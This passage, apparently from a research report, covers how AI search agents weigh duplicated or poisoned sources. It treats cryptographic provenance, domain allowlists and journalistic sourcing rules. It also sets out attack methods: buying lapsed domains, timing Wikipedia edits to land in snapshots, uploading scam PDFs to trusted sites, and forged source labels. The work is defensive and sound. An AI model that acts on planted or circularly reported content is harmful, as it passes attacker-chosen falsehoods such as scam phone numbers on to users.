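In two further cases, about HIV and lung cancer, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence trial by trial. GPT-5.5's false corroborations fell from four in five attempts to none in both cases, and it still used the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the mistake in every attempt. The numbers are very small, and repeated attempts at one case show only that a model is consistent. Many of the smaller models' answers also broke the required format and weren't counted.

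### What a second message adds

Like the web search agents that used pages they could identify as unreliable, models given simpler tasks can answer with solutions they can identify as wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve openly available models wrong solutions to logic problems in which checking a solution is much easier than finding one. When asked only to check the solutions and allowed to write out their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90 per cent of them. When asked to solve the problems with the wrong solutions in front of them, all twelve gave as their answers 93 to 100 per cent of the solutions they had rejected when checking.

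Kawada and Kellis also measured the effect of repetition directly, using arithmetic problems and nine of the models. Each model received a message from a calculator or a user proposing an answer, sometimes followed by a second message. The researchers recorded how far each message moved the model's odds towards the proposed answer. A second, different message that agreed with the first had less effect than it would have alone, and the shortfall was 39 to 71 per cent of the first message's effect. When the second message was an exact repeat from the same tool, the models largely discounted it.

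Kawada and Kellis explain the smaller effect of a different second message without assuming that the models judge origins, although the pattern resembles careful counting. In their account, each new message makes a model give less weight to whatever it already favoured, including the effect of the first message. The same discount would apply if the two messages were independent. The models also gave later messages more weight than earlier ones, although the order of independent evidence shouldn't matter.

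The discount for exact repeats seems to conflict with the experiment on invented people, in which copies were so persuasive. One likely reason is that the repeated message came from one tool, while the three reprints carried the names of three newspapers. Llama 3.2 also ignored copies when they all came from one newspaper. However, phi4 did not ignore them, and the two experiments used different models and tasks, so this can only be part of the explanation.

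### When to remove copies and when to instruct the model

When a report really is a copy, removing it before the model reads it is better than adding a note, which the model may not follow. Removal matters most for Llama 3.2 and phi4, though Llama also accepted fewer true claims when detectors removed copies.

When two reports share a source but contain separate work, such as a second analysis of a trial or another interview with the same witness, the system should keep both and label them with their common origin. An instruction to combine evidence by origin can then keep a model like GPT-5.5 from treating the reports as independent confirmation. If a capable model already has good information about how the reports depend on one another, a gentle note about their shared source is safer than an order to count each source once.

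That order is worth considering when reports from one source are close to copies and the model counts them separately. In Shao and colleagues' cases, at a dependence of 0.3, counting every report as independent produces an error of 0.009, compared with 0.024 under the strict rule. At 0.6, the errors are 0.021 and 0.012, so the strict rule becomes the better choice somewhere between those two levels. Poisoning strengthens the case for the strict rule, because an attacker can send far more than three copies, and each extra copy adds to the error of a system that counts them all.

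An organisation that doesn't know how dependent its sources are on one another can still test an instruction. It can have the model answer past questions with known answers, both with and without the instruction, and compare the two Brier scores. Shao and colleagues recommend adopting the instruction only if the improvement is clearly larger than its extra cost, and repeating the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. Their full set of 14,400 requests cost between $0.43 and $80 per model.

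Labels and instructions both depend on someone identifying the origins correctly. If a model reacts to a note about shared sources as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, an attacker could suppress a true story by attaching a false note to it. A system therefore shouldn't accept source labels it can't verify.

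## Provenance records and authenticity signals

Cryptography can make some source labels verifiable. A provenance check can answer up to four questions about a document, but the document can be false even if all the answers are correct.

| Question | Record that can answer it | How the document can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | Digital signature | The publisher lied or made a mistake |
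| Has it changed since? | Cryptographic hash | The error was there from the start |
| When did it appear? | Time-stamp or archived copy | It was already false on that date |
| What was it derived from? | Lineage record | The original was wrong |

A provenance check can still help an agent work out how many origins a claim has and reject documents whose stated source is false.

### Hashes and signatures

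A cryptographic hash is a long number that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore confirm that two files are identical, but it can't recognise an edited reprint. Copy detectors use a different kind of number, which small edits mostly leave unchanged.

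A hash published beside an article gives little protection, because an attacker who can change the article can usually change the hash too. A digital signature solves this in four steps.

1. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public.
2. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues a certificate stating whose public key it is.
3. The publisher's software hashes the article and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash.
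4. The reader's software hashes the article again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

An attacker can't realistically forge the signature without the private key, but could steal the key, get a certificate in a misleading name, or republish the text without the signature.

Almost every website already uses certificates for HTTPS, the secure form of web connection. The Web Almanac, a yearly survey of web technology, found HTTPS in over 98.8 per cent of requests from mobile devices in its 2025 edition. HTTPS lets a program confirm that it has reached the right domain and that nobody altered the page on the way. But this check covers only the connection, so an agent that gets a passage from a search company has to trust the company's record of where it came from. A domain can also change hands, and an attacker can register one. Thomas Germain's hot-dog article would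 pass the check, because it was on his website.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records that can stay with a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that builds on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes the standard for them. The January 2026 version describes the following process (C2PA, 2026).

1. A camera or program writes statements about the file, such as which device made it, what edits it has had and which other files went into it.
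2. It hashes the content, which ties the statements to that file.
3. It lists the statements and hashes in a "claim" and signs it.
4. It puts everything into a package called a manifest, which it embeds in the file or stores elsewhere.
5. The reader's software checks the signature, the certificate and the hashes.

Under its principles, C2PA does not judge whether provenance data is good or bad. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard's only security claims are that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The signing software may exclude other parts from the hash, but C2PA limits these exclusions to the manifest and descriptive data, such as an unverified user name. Someone could therefore change that name without failing the check.

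A valid credential may also not name the publisher. Since January 2024, C2PA's default list of trusted certificates has been intended for hardware and software, so a reader's software can use it to confirm which program signed an article but not which newspaper published it. To identify the newspaper, the software needs its own list of publishers or an extension to the standard that identifies creators.

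Attackers can get around provenance credentials in several ways. The easiest is to remove them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, format conversion and most uploads do this anyway. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attackers replacing a manifest with one that contains different claims. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone could also discredit another person's genuine photograph by signing it as synthetic.

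### Credentials for text

Content Credentials began with media files and added support for plain text only in December 2025. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in the later version 2.4. A web page can carry the manifest, or a link to it, in its header. Source code and similar files can hold one in a comment. Plain text can hold one in invisible characters, with a different character for each of the 256 possible byte values.

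Encypher, which sells related services, says that the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. They are also easy to delete. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, includes an example that removes them and leaves the visible text unchanged. According to the documentation, the standard reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee responsible for the Unicode standard that the method breaks Unicode's rules for these characters. They suggest that the EU's AI Act, which requires AI providers to mark generated text, may be adding to the urgency. Such a mark would show that a model wrote a text, but not where the claims in it came from.

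Retrieval systems usually cut pages into passages, and a passage has a different hash from the page it came from. A search service would therefore have to check the page's credentials before cutting it up, then store the result with each passage.

Very little of the web carries these credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a measurement by the news industry's technical standards body, found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 per cent) on 1 July 2026, up from 0.09 per cent in May. No similar count seems to exist for articles, where support is newer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, written by promoters of the standard, describes the start of a shift from "supported" to "relied upon", but the IPTC figures suggest agents can't yet rely on finding credentials.

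### Dates that the author doesn't control

An attacker can put any date on a page, so a useful date has to come from someone else. A time-stamping service signs a file's hash together with the current time. C2PA calls this "proof of existence" in its guidance for developers. A web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine similarly saves a copy of a page and records when it was saved.

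Timestamping services and web archives can both show that a text existed by a certain date, though it may be older. These records can help an agent work out which of several copies came first, or notice that someone recently rewrote an old page. To create a false early date, an attacker would have to compromise the service or archive. It is easier to plant a page early and wait, or to show the archive's crawler a different page from the one agents see. An accurate date also doesn't stop an attack like CorruptRAG, which presents a false claim as a recent update.

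Using archived copies requires nothing from publishers, but coverage is uneven because sites can block archive crawlers. No one appears to have measured how many of the pages that agents retrieve have an archived copy. New and obscure pages, where poisoning is easiest, are probably the least likely to have one.

### Lineage records in a chain of agents

When agents summarise pages for one another, the last agent in the chain needs to know which documents the reports it receives came from. A lineage record passes that information from agent to agent.

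1. The retrieval system gives each document an identifier, such as its hash.
2. When an agent writes a report, the software running it attaches the identifiers of everything the agent read.
3. If another agent uses that report, its own output inherits the identifiers.
4. The program that combines the reports groups those with shared identifiers.

Bara surveys several 2026 proposals of this kind, including one by Xu that uses identifiers based on content and one by Wu that reduces the weight of reports with a common origin. In Wu's rule, each of $m$ such reports gets a weight of

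$$\kappa_m = \frac{1}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

Adding up the $m$ weights gives the effective-number formula. Five exact copies ($\rho = 1$) get a fifth of a vote each. Five sources with $\rho = 0.5$ get a third of a vote each, or about 1.7 votes together.

Software outside the agent should write the provenance record, because an attacker who controls an agent that writes its own record can leave out identifiers. But that software can record only what the agent read, not what it used. If every agent reads the same background document, all their reports will seem related, and the system may discount real corroboration. The record also starts at retrieval, so it doesn't show earlier copying. Two pages that copied the same press release have different hashes and look like separate origins unless something else connects them.

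Web pages rarely include a record of where their content came from, but software packages sometimes do. The download page for Encypher's library lists each file's hash, the account that published it, an entry in a public log, and the exact version of the source code it was built from. These details answer all four questions, but they don't show that the code is safe to run.

### A signed press release on five websites

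Suppose a battery maker signs a press release saying its new battery passed a fire test. Five news sites reprint it, and an agent finds all five copies. Assume the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and that such releases are right 70 per cent of the time.

If the agent treats the reprints as independent, it calculates the probability that the battery passed as

$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5} \approx 0.986$$

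If the agent can match all five to the signed release, it counts one origin and stays at 0.700. The signature stops the agent from counting the statement five times, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, because a company can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. The signature also shows whether the company really made the announcement, which protects against a release forged in the company's name.

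Most sites would lose the credentials when reprinting the signed original, and any reprint with a changed word would fail the hash check, so the agent still needs a copy detector to match the reprints to the original. If one site also called the testing laboratory, its article contains new evidence that the agent should keep.

Different valid signatures are poor evidence that articles have separate origins, even though a shared signature is good evidence of a shared origin. Five newspapers can each sign their own version of the same press release, or one attacker can obtain five certificates and sign an article with each.

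### Source labels that nobody has checked

Language models can give weight to a claimed source without proof. Kawada and Kellis tested this by giving nine models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers. For $4 \times 28 + 15$, a model might see 137 instead of 127. They kept the wrong answer the same while changing its claimed source.

All nine models adopted wrong answers more often when they came from a tool than when they came from a user. The models also gave less weight to the answers they had favoured beforehand. Calling the tool a calculator rather than something else made little difference. Wording mattered more in messages from users. All nine models adopted the user's number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points, even though no calculator was involved.

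These were arithmetic problems, not web pages, and Metales and colleagues found that source labels don't always sway models, even when the labels name famous news organisations. But if certain words make a model more likely to accept a claim, anyone who can write those words can get the same effect. Kawada and Kellis prove that when the same text could have come from either of two origins, no one can tell which from the text alone.

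The retrieval system has to attach source labels based on what it recorded when it fetched the page, rather than copy them from the page. It can protect a label with a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the passage, the label and a secret key. A program outside the model recalculates the code and accepts the label only if the codes match. An attacker without the key can write "verified by Reuters" on a page but can't produce a matching code.

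Claude Opus 5 nearly always accepted Wang and Mannby's forged correction notice once it carried a convincing catalogue line. If the archive had issued each catalogue line with a code, a checking program would have rejected the forged one. That program, rather than the model, should also count how many separate origins the sources have, since a model that reads a genuine label and a fake one in the same prompt may confuse them.

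### Reputation scores

Once a system knows who published a page, it can consider how often that publisher has been right. A publisher's track record is weaker evidence than a signature because it concerns past pages rather than the one being checked. An early large attempt to measure accuracy was *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a Google research project led by Xin Luna Dong. The method extracted simple facts from web pages and estimated each source's accuracy from how many seemed correct, allowing for extraction errors. The team used it to score 119 million pages from 2.8 billion extracted facts.

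An attacker can earn a good score of this kind by copying true facts for a while before publishing a lie. A site can also be accurate about birthdays and capital cities but unreliable about its own products.

Newer retrieval systems use source ratings directly, with mixed results. Weighting votes by reliability helped in Hwang and colleagues' system, but TriShieldRAG's trust scores, which rely partly on source ratings, gave no measurable protection.

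TriShieldRAG's formula also shows how ratings can favour established sites. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a passage from a top-rated source scores at least 0.45, so it passes the 0.35 threshold regardless of its content. An attacker therefore only needs to get a false article onto such a site. A perfectly relevant passage from a source rated zero passes only if its word overlap with the other passages is at least 0.43. A passage from an honest but unknown site would fail if it reported something new in words the other pages don't use.

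### What signing costs, and who pays

Signing works only if publishers add credentials, other sites preserve them and search services check them. C2PA (2025) chose existing certificate formats to make adoption easier, but a publisher still has to store its private keys safely, replace them if they are stolen, and re-sign any article it corrects. Encypher sells key storage and automated revocation as a service. Large news organisations can probably manage or pay for this more easily than a local paper or an individual blogger. Some people, such as witnesses in dangerous places, also have good reasons not to identify themselves.

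At present, a missing signature says almost nothing about whether a page is honest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats missing credentials as leaving the origin unresolved. Suppose half the pages on some subject are planted, no planted page has credentials, and honest pages have them at the IPTC's rate for images, 0.22 per cent. The probability that an unsigned page is planted is then

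$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.9978} \approx 0.5006$$

A system that accepted only signed pages would reject 99.78 per cent of the honest ones.

If 90 per cent of honest publishers signed and attackers still didn't, the same calculation would give 0.91. A system would have good reason to distrust unsigned pages, but it would also be much more likely to disbelieve the remaining 10 per cent of honest publishers. Attackers would also have more reason to buy certificates, making signatures less reassuring. At current levels of adoption, a system loses less true information if it uses valid signatures to group reports and treats the origin of unsigned pages as unknown.

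## Why lists of trusted domains fail

Few pages carry signatures, but every page has a web address, so developers can use the address as an easier test of provenance. An allowlist is a list of web domains, fixed in advance by the developer, that a system may trust or retrieve from. When the agent searches, the search tool removes results from any other domain before the model reads them.

The table draws on OpenAI's *Web search*, Anthropic's *Server tools* and, for Google, the documentation of a Posit software library. With both OpenAI and Anthropic, listing a domain also admits all its subdomains, which are named parts of the domain, such as the part a university gives to one department.

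| Provider | List of allowed domains | List of blocked domains | Smallest unit a developer can list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | Subdomain |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but not alongside an allowed list | Section of a site for searching, subdomain for opening pages |
| Google | Not listed | Yes | Not stated |

Posit's page leaves out OpenAI's blocked list, so it may be out of date on Google too. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, an administrator can also restrict the domains for a whole organisation, which gives all its agents the same list.

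Domain filters may not always work. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is one developer's report, and it concerns blocked domains, not allowed ones. But OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, so other developers can run the same check.

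An allowlist stops the simplest attacks. Almost no list would include Thomas Germain's personal website or a site that a scammer registered last week. But a list is safe only if the people who earned a site's reputation still control its pages. An attacker can get around the list by taking over a listed domain, editing a page on it or uploading a file to it.

### Domains that change hands

A domain's holder pays a regular fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much an attacker could gain by buying lapsed domains. They studied image datasets for training AI models, whose makers publish them as lists of links and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites, sometimes years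 later. By then a domain may have a new owner, who can put a different image at the old address.

| Collection | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |

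At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, cost less than $60 a year. For $1,000, the share was between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent, depending on the dataset, but this estimate is rougher because the range in the paper's text doesn't quite match its table. Older datasets were the most exposed, but even COYO-700M had links to lapsed domains on the day it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year gathering them.

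The researchers then bought six lapsed domains from each of the ten collections they first studied and recorded who requested the images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served an error message instead of a false image. They also obtained valid certificates for the domains, so a program that checked for a secure connection would have found nothing wrong.

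Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had used this attack and found none, though criminals had bought lapsed domains for other purposes, such as stealing data through the old domains of defunct banks. Their figures are for training, where an attacker needs a certain share of the data. An agent that searches the web might need to read only one false page, so a single domain could be enough. That domain may cost more than the study's average, which excluded domains held by resellers because they are often expensive. Resellers are more likely to buy a closed newspaper's domain than a forgotten image host's.

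### Pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia is an obvious candidate for an allowlist because AI products cite it often. But anyone can edit most of its articles, so an attacker can change them without taking over the domain.

Carlini and colleagues measured how long editors took to reverse the edits they rejected on the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. About half of those edits lasted less than five minutes, but 32 per cent lasted more than an hour and about 10 per cent more than a day. They report an average of 2.5 hours, which must be slightly too low if one edit in ten lasted more than a day. The measurements also leave out false edits that nobody noticed.

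An agent that reads a live Wikipedia article has a fairly small chance of seeing a false edit that editors later reverse. The risk is greater for a system that loads a snapshot, one of the complete copies of Wikipedia that its operators release for download. At the time of the study, the operators copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a snapshot includes a false edit, the edit stays there even after editors correct the article, and everyone who loads that snapshot gets the same error.

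An edit made at a random moment would seldom be in place when the copying program reached the article. With two snapshots a month and an average life of 2.5 hours, the chance is about 0.7 per cent. But the program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach each one:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

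Here $t_i$ is the time when the program copies article $i$, $t_0$ is the time when the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot. Wikipedia's operators published the start times, and the researchers used the record of edits to estimate when the program had reached each article in the previous snapshot. Most predicted copying times were accurate to within about half an hour. An attacker who made each edit just before the predicted time could have inserted false content into an estimated 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. These figures ignore bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so nobody could realistically poison that much of Wikipedia at once. An attacker with a single target would have less trouble with those limits and could try again at the next snapshot.

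Administrators can restrict editing of a disputed article to established accounts, but an attacker can choose a quiet article or, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a language with fewer moderators. Live search tools can have a similar problem if they rely on stored pages. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation for its agents describes a "cached" mode that searches saved web content without going online.

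### Files that strangers upload

In September 2026 researchers at Vigilance Security described Dark Sourcery, a campaign that plants false customer-service numbers where AI systems will find them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get a scammer's number. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the campaign has targeted 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, and thousands of new posts appear daily on government and university websites and social networks. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that the scammers deliberately combined respected institutions' sites with forums and reviews. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers called some of the numbers and reached people posing as support staff.

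All three articles draw on Vigilance's research, so they count as one source. IlSoftware.it cautions that the figure of 374 is Vigilance's own count. Two other security companies had separately observed the same technique in 2025, which is better corroboration.

ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* reports that dozens of PDFs with false contact details were uploaded to a University of Michigan file-sharing service within 24 hours. ZeroFox's analysts found more on two Texas A&M University subdomains and on the sites of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator and an Alzheimer's research centre at Washington University in St. Louis. An allowlist that included a university's main domain would have admitted the files on its subdomains.

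*Threat Actors Use File Upload Bugs to Distribute Fake Support Numbers* (Jawa, 2025) explains how some of these files get there. Many sites have forms that let visitors attach a document. Some forms built with Drupal, a common program for running websites, store the attachment as soon as the visitor selects it, even if the visitor never submits the form. If the storage folder is public, search engines can find the file. Jawa's team tested this with a harmless PDF, which was immediately available to the public on the host's own domain. The scammer therefore doesn't need a password or a way to break into the site.

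Another security company, Aurascape, has reported scam numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo. It's less clear how much the hosts' reputations contribute. ZeroFox says Gemini and Copilot score sources partly by domain and favour government and university addresses, but it describes no test of this. The files may rank well simply because they repeat the question a customer would ask, as PoisonedRAG's planted texts do.

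Requiring two listed domains to agree wouldn't solve the problem. A scammer can upload the same PDF to two university websites, and a program that counts domains would then treat one person's lie as corroborated.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix for lapsed domains is to look up each listed name in the public registration records and suspend it if it has changed hands. A hundred lookups a day cost almost nothing, but someone has to investigate the alarms. When Carlini and colleagues combined registration dates with changes to the images in one collection, they found three suspicious domains. One had gone to a reseller who was showing advertisements. The original owners of the other two had let the registration lapse and then renewed it. Agents would lose access to an honest site while someone investigated a case like these last two. Registration records also don't show false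 edits or uploaded files.

Pinning protects against all three kinds of tampering. The developer records the hash of each page after checking it, and the system later rejects the page if its hash has changed. The maintainers of six of the image collections adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But pinning also rejects every page that has changed for an innocent reason. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Pinning would have rejected the other 62 per cent of the images still online, though site owners may only have resized or recompressed many of them. News pages change far more often than images. Pinning suits documents that should never change, such as a published standard, but it can't help an agent that needs today's news.

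A system can instead prefer versions of a page that have been up for some time. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. By their figures, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would cut the share of bad edits that survive from about 50 per cent to 10 per cent. An agent that followed the same rule for live pages would also receive every true update a day late. Waiting helps only if someone checks the page in the meantime. Nobody reviews a scam PDF in a forgotten upload folder, however old it gets, and someone who buys a lapsed domain can wait until its new pages are old enough to pass.

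Wikipedia could avoid the delay by copying its articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues estimate that spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of articles, if attackers don't keep restoring their edits.

To exclude uploads, a developer can list only the sections of a site that its staff write. Anthropic's search filter allows this, so an entry could cover a university's news section but not its upload folder. However, Anthropic's tool for opening pages matches only domains, so an entry that names a section never matches anything. A developer who wants the agent to open those news pages must allow the whole domain or subdomain. Someone also has to learn how each site is organised and update the list when a site changes.

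Site owners can deal with uploads more directly. Jawa advises them to store a file only after the visitor submits the form, disable anonymous public uploads where possible, and block search engines from the upload folders. An agent's developer can't make site owners take these steps, though, and removing a file doesn't remove its copies. Globes reports that archived versions of deleted posts continue to reach AI systems.

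The best list of trusted domains for finding a company's telephone number may contain only the company's own, because the company decides what its number is. Few other questions have a single authority.

### The cost of a short list

A shorter list gives an attacker fewer domains to exploit, but makes agents depend more on each one. Suppose each listed domain has a 1 per cent chance per year of falling under an attacker's control, and agents draw their answers equally from all of them.

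| Domains on the list | Chance that at least one falls | Share of answers exposed when one falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

In both cases, an average of 1 per cent of answers are exposed to a corrupted source. With five domains, corruption is rare, but when it happens it affects a fifth of all answers at once, in every organisation that uses the same list.

OpenAI's documentation gives a sample list of five domains for a medical question: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the US Food and Drug Administration. All but the World Health Organization belong to one US government department, so a policy change there could affect four of the five. A list can also have more origins than domains, since PubMed alone indexes the work of many separate research groups.

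Narrow lists also exclude a lot of true information. A list limited to the 25 most-cited sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit would have removed more than three-quarters of what the AI products cited. Much of the loss would be from small sites, where first-hand reports often appear. If a town council announces a factory closure on its own website and five national newspapers repeat it, a list of national newspapers would admit all five copies and exclude their only source.

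## Source rules from journalism and intelligence analysis

When five newspapers repeat a town council's announcement, a careful editor checks with the council instead of treating the five reports as independent confirmation. Journalists, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have written rules for tracing claims to their original source, and an AI agent can follow some of them.

### The two-source rule and its exceptions

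The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, an older guide for staff of its news website, became public through the Leveson Inquiry into the British press. It generally requires two independent sources for a story, typically the main news agencies or a stringer (a freelance reporter who regularly supplies the BBC). One source is enough if it is a BBC correspondent, or if the Associated Press is reporting a White House statement. According to the BBC's *Breaking News* guidance, the UK desk sometimes runs a story from the Press Association alone, but treats a specific death toll with caution until BBC material or telephone calls confirm it.

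The BBC also expects editors to use what they know about individual reporters, for example that a Reuters correspondent is also a trusted BBC stringer. This gives editors a reason to trust the Reuters copy, but it also means that a Reuters story and a stringer's story from the same city may be one person's work, which an editor couldn't tell from the text.

Reuters' *Standards & Values* advises that two or more sources are better than one, but it doesn't require two for every story. Reuters publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and such stories need special authorisation. Reporters must consider an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. They must never write "sources" when they have only one. An agent would break this rule if it wrote "several sites report" about five reprints of one article.

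A commentary from the Canadian Journalism Foundation notes that several major news organisations' codes are imprecise about the two-source rule, and that two sources may now be two blogs making the same assertion. Two newspapers may also be relying on the same source. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) found that 60 per cent of the British newspaper articles and 34 per cent of the broadcast stories they studied came wholly or mainly from agency copy or publicity material. Metales and colleagues' program linked only one article in five to a near-copy, partly because it misses rewritten stories.

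### Grading the source and the claim separately

Military intelligence officers often grade reports with the Admiralty code, which NATO forces also use. It gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
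| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Can't be judged | 6 | Can't be judged |

A newspaper with an excellent record can print an improbable claim (A5), and an unknown website can publish something that independent sources confirm (F1). F means that the officer has no basis for judging the source, not that the source is worse than an E, and it is the right grade for most pages an agent finds. A claim with one origin shouldn't get a 1, however good the source is or however many sites repeat it, but an officer who mistakes copies for independent confirmation may give it one.

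The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for the intelligence agencies' written analysis. Its Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a reference wherever a judgement depends on a source. The reference should be to "the most original source" that gives the information in a usable form. Analysts describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its age and the chance of deliberate deception. If they cite something that may change, such as an internet post, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. An urgent report can go out without references, but the agency must reissue it with them within 30 days.

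The directive also strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a summary that explains which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". Its glossary doesn't define corroboration. Federal News Network reports that a later standard adds rules for citing public and commercial data, including AI services.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists nine standards. The first requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and another requires them to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an event, expressed in fixed terms such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The battery maker's signed press release has a 70 per cent chance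 of being right, so an analyst would call its claim "likely" but would have little confidence in that judgement because it depends on one interested party.

Medical reviewers have the most explicit rule about counting sources. The Cochrane Handbook, the standard guide to reviews that combine clinical trials, instructs reviewers to link all the reports of one study and count them as one study. Reviewers look for matching trial registration numbers, authors, locations, dates and numbers of patients. If still unsure, they can ask the researchers. They keep the secondary reports, which may contain details missing from the main paper. Shao and colleagues' experiment instead instructed models to use only each source's earliest report, which made some models' answers worse. A reviewer following the Cochrane rule would link the two papers from the STRIVE migraine trial, which GPT-5.5 counted as independent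 corroboration.

### One source that looked like several

Circular reporting happens when the same claim arrives by a second route and looks like independent confirmation. Experienced analysts can miss the shared origin, as they did twice before the 2003 Iraq War.

In 2001 and 2002, US agencies received several reports from a foreign intelligence service, widely identified as Italy's, that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome what appeared to be papers from the deal. Because the papers had arrived by a different route, they seemed to confirm the reports. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that the papers were forgeries. The CIA then concluded that the earlier reports had been based on the same forgeries, according to the 2005 report of the US commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles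 Robb.

Britain had also claimed that Iraq sought uranium in Africa. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence concluded in 2004 that this claim was well founded, because it came from several other sources and the government didn't have the forged papers when it made its assessment. The government didn't publish the intelligence, so outsiders can't check whether those sources were independent.

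The other failure concerned an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost a hundred reports. The Germans had refused to let US officers question him freely, and when the CIA finally questioned him in 2004, it found that his account was not credible. The Silberman–Robb commission found that nearly all the US intelligence about these laboratories came from him and that he had invented his account. The few other sources added little. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but his claim still appeared in that October's national estimate of Iraq's weapons.

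Analysts in the Niger case needed to trace two kinds of evidence back to one set of papers. In the Curveball case, they knew that the reports came from one man, but they relied on the number and detail of the reports and checked too little. According to the US National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to require reviews of the agencies' analytic methods. Directive 203 followed in 2007.

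### The Google update that never happened

AI-written websites can produce circular reporting without anyone intending it. In 2025 Lily Ray, a search consultant, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for recent news about her field. It described a nonexistent Google update, the "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), she reports that both of Perplexity's citations led to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The same story appeared on other sites, and months later ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were still describing how the update had changed search results. When she questioned a model further, it seemed to have the information that there had been no such update.

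Ray's working theory is that the update began as an AI hallucination in one article, which other sites' automated systems copied until there were enough pages for AI search engines to cite. She didn't trace the first article. If she is right, the blogs looked like separate trade publications but all repeated the same hallucination, and none had any information from Google.

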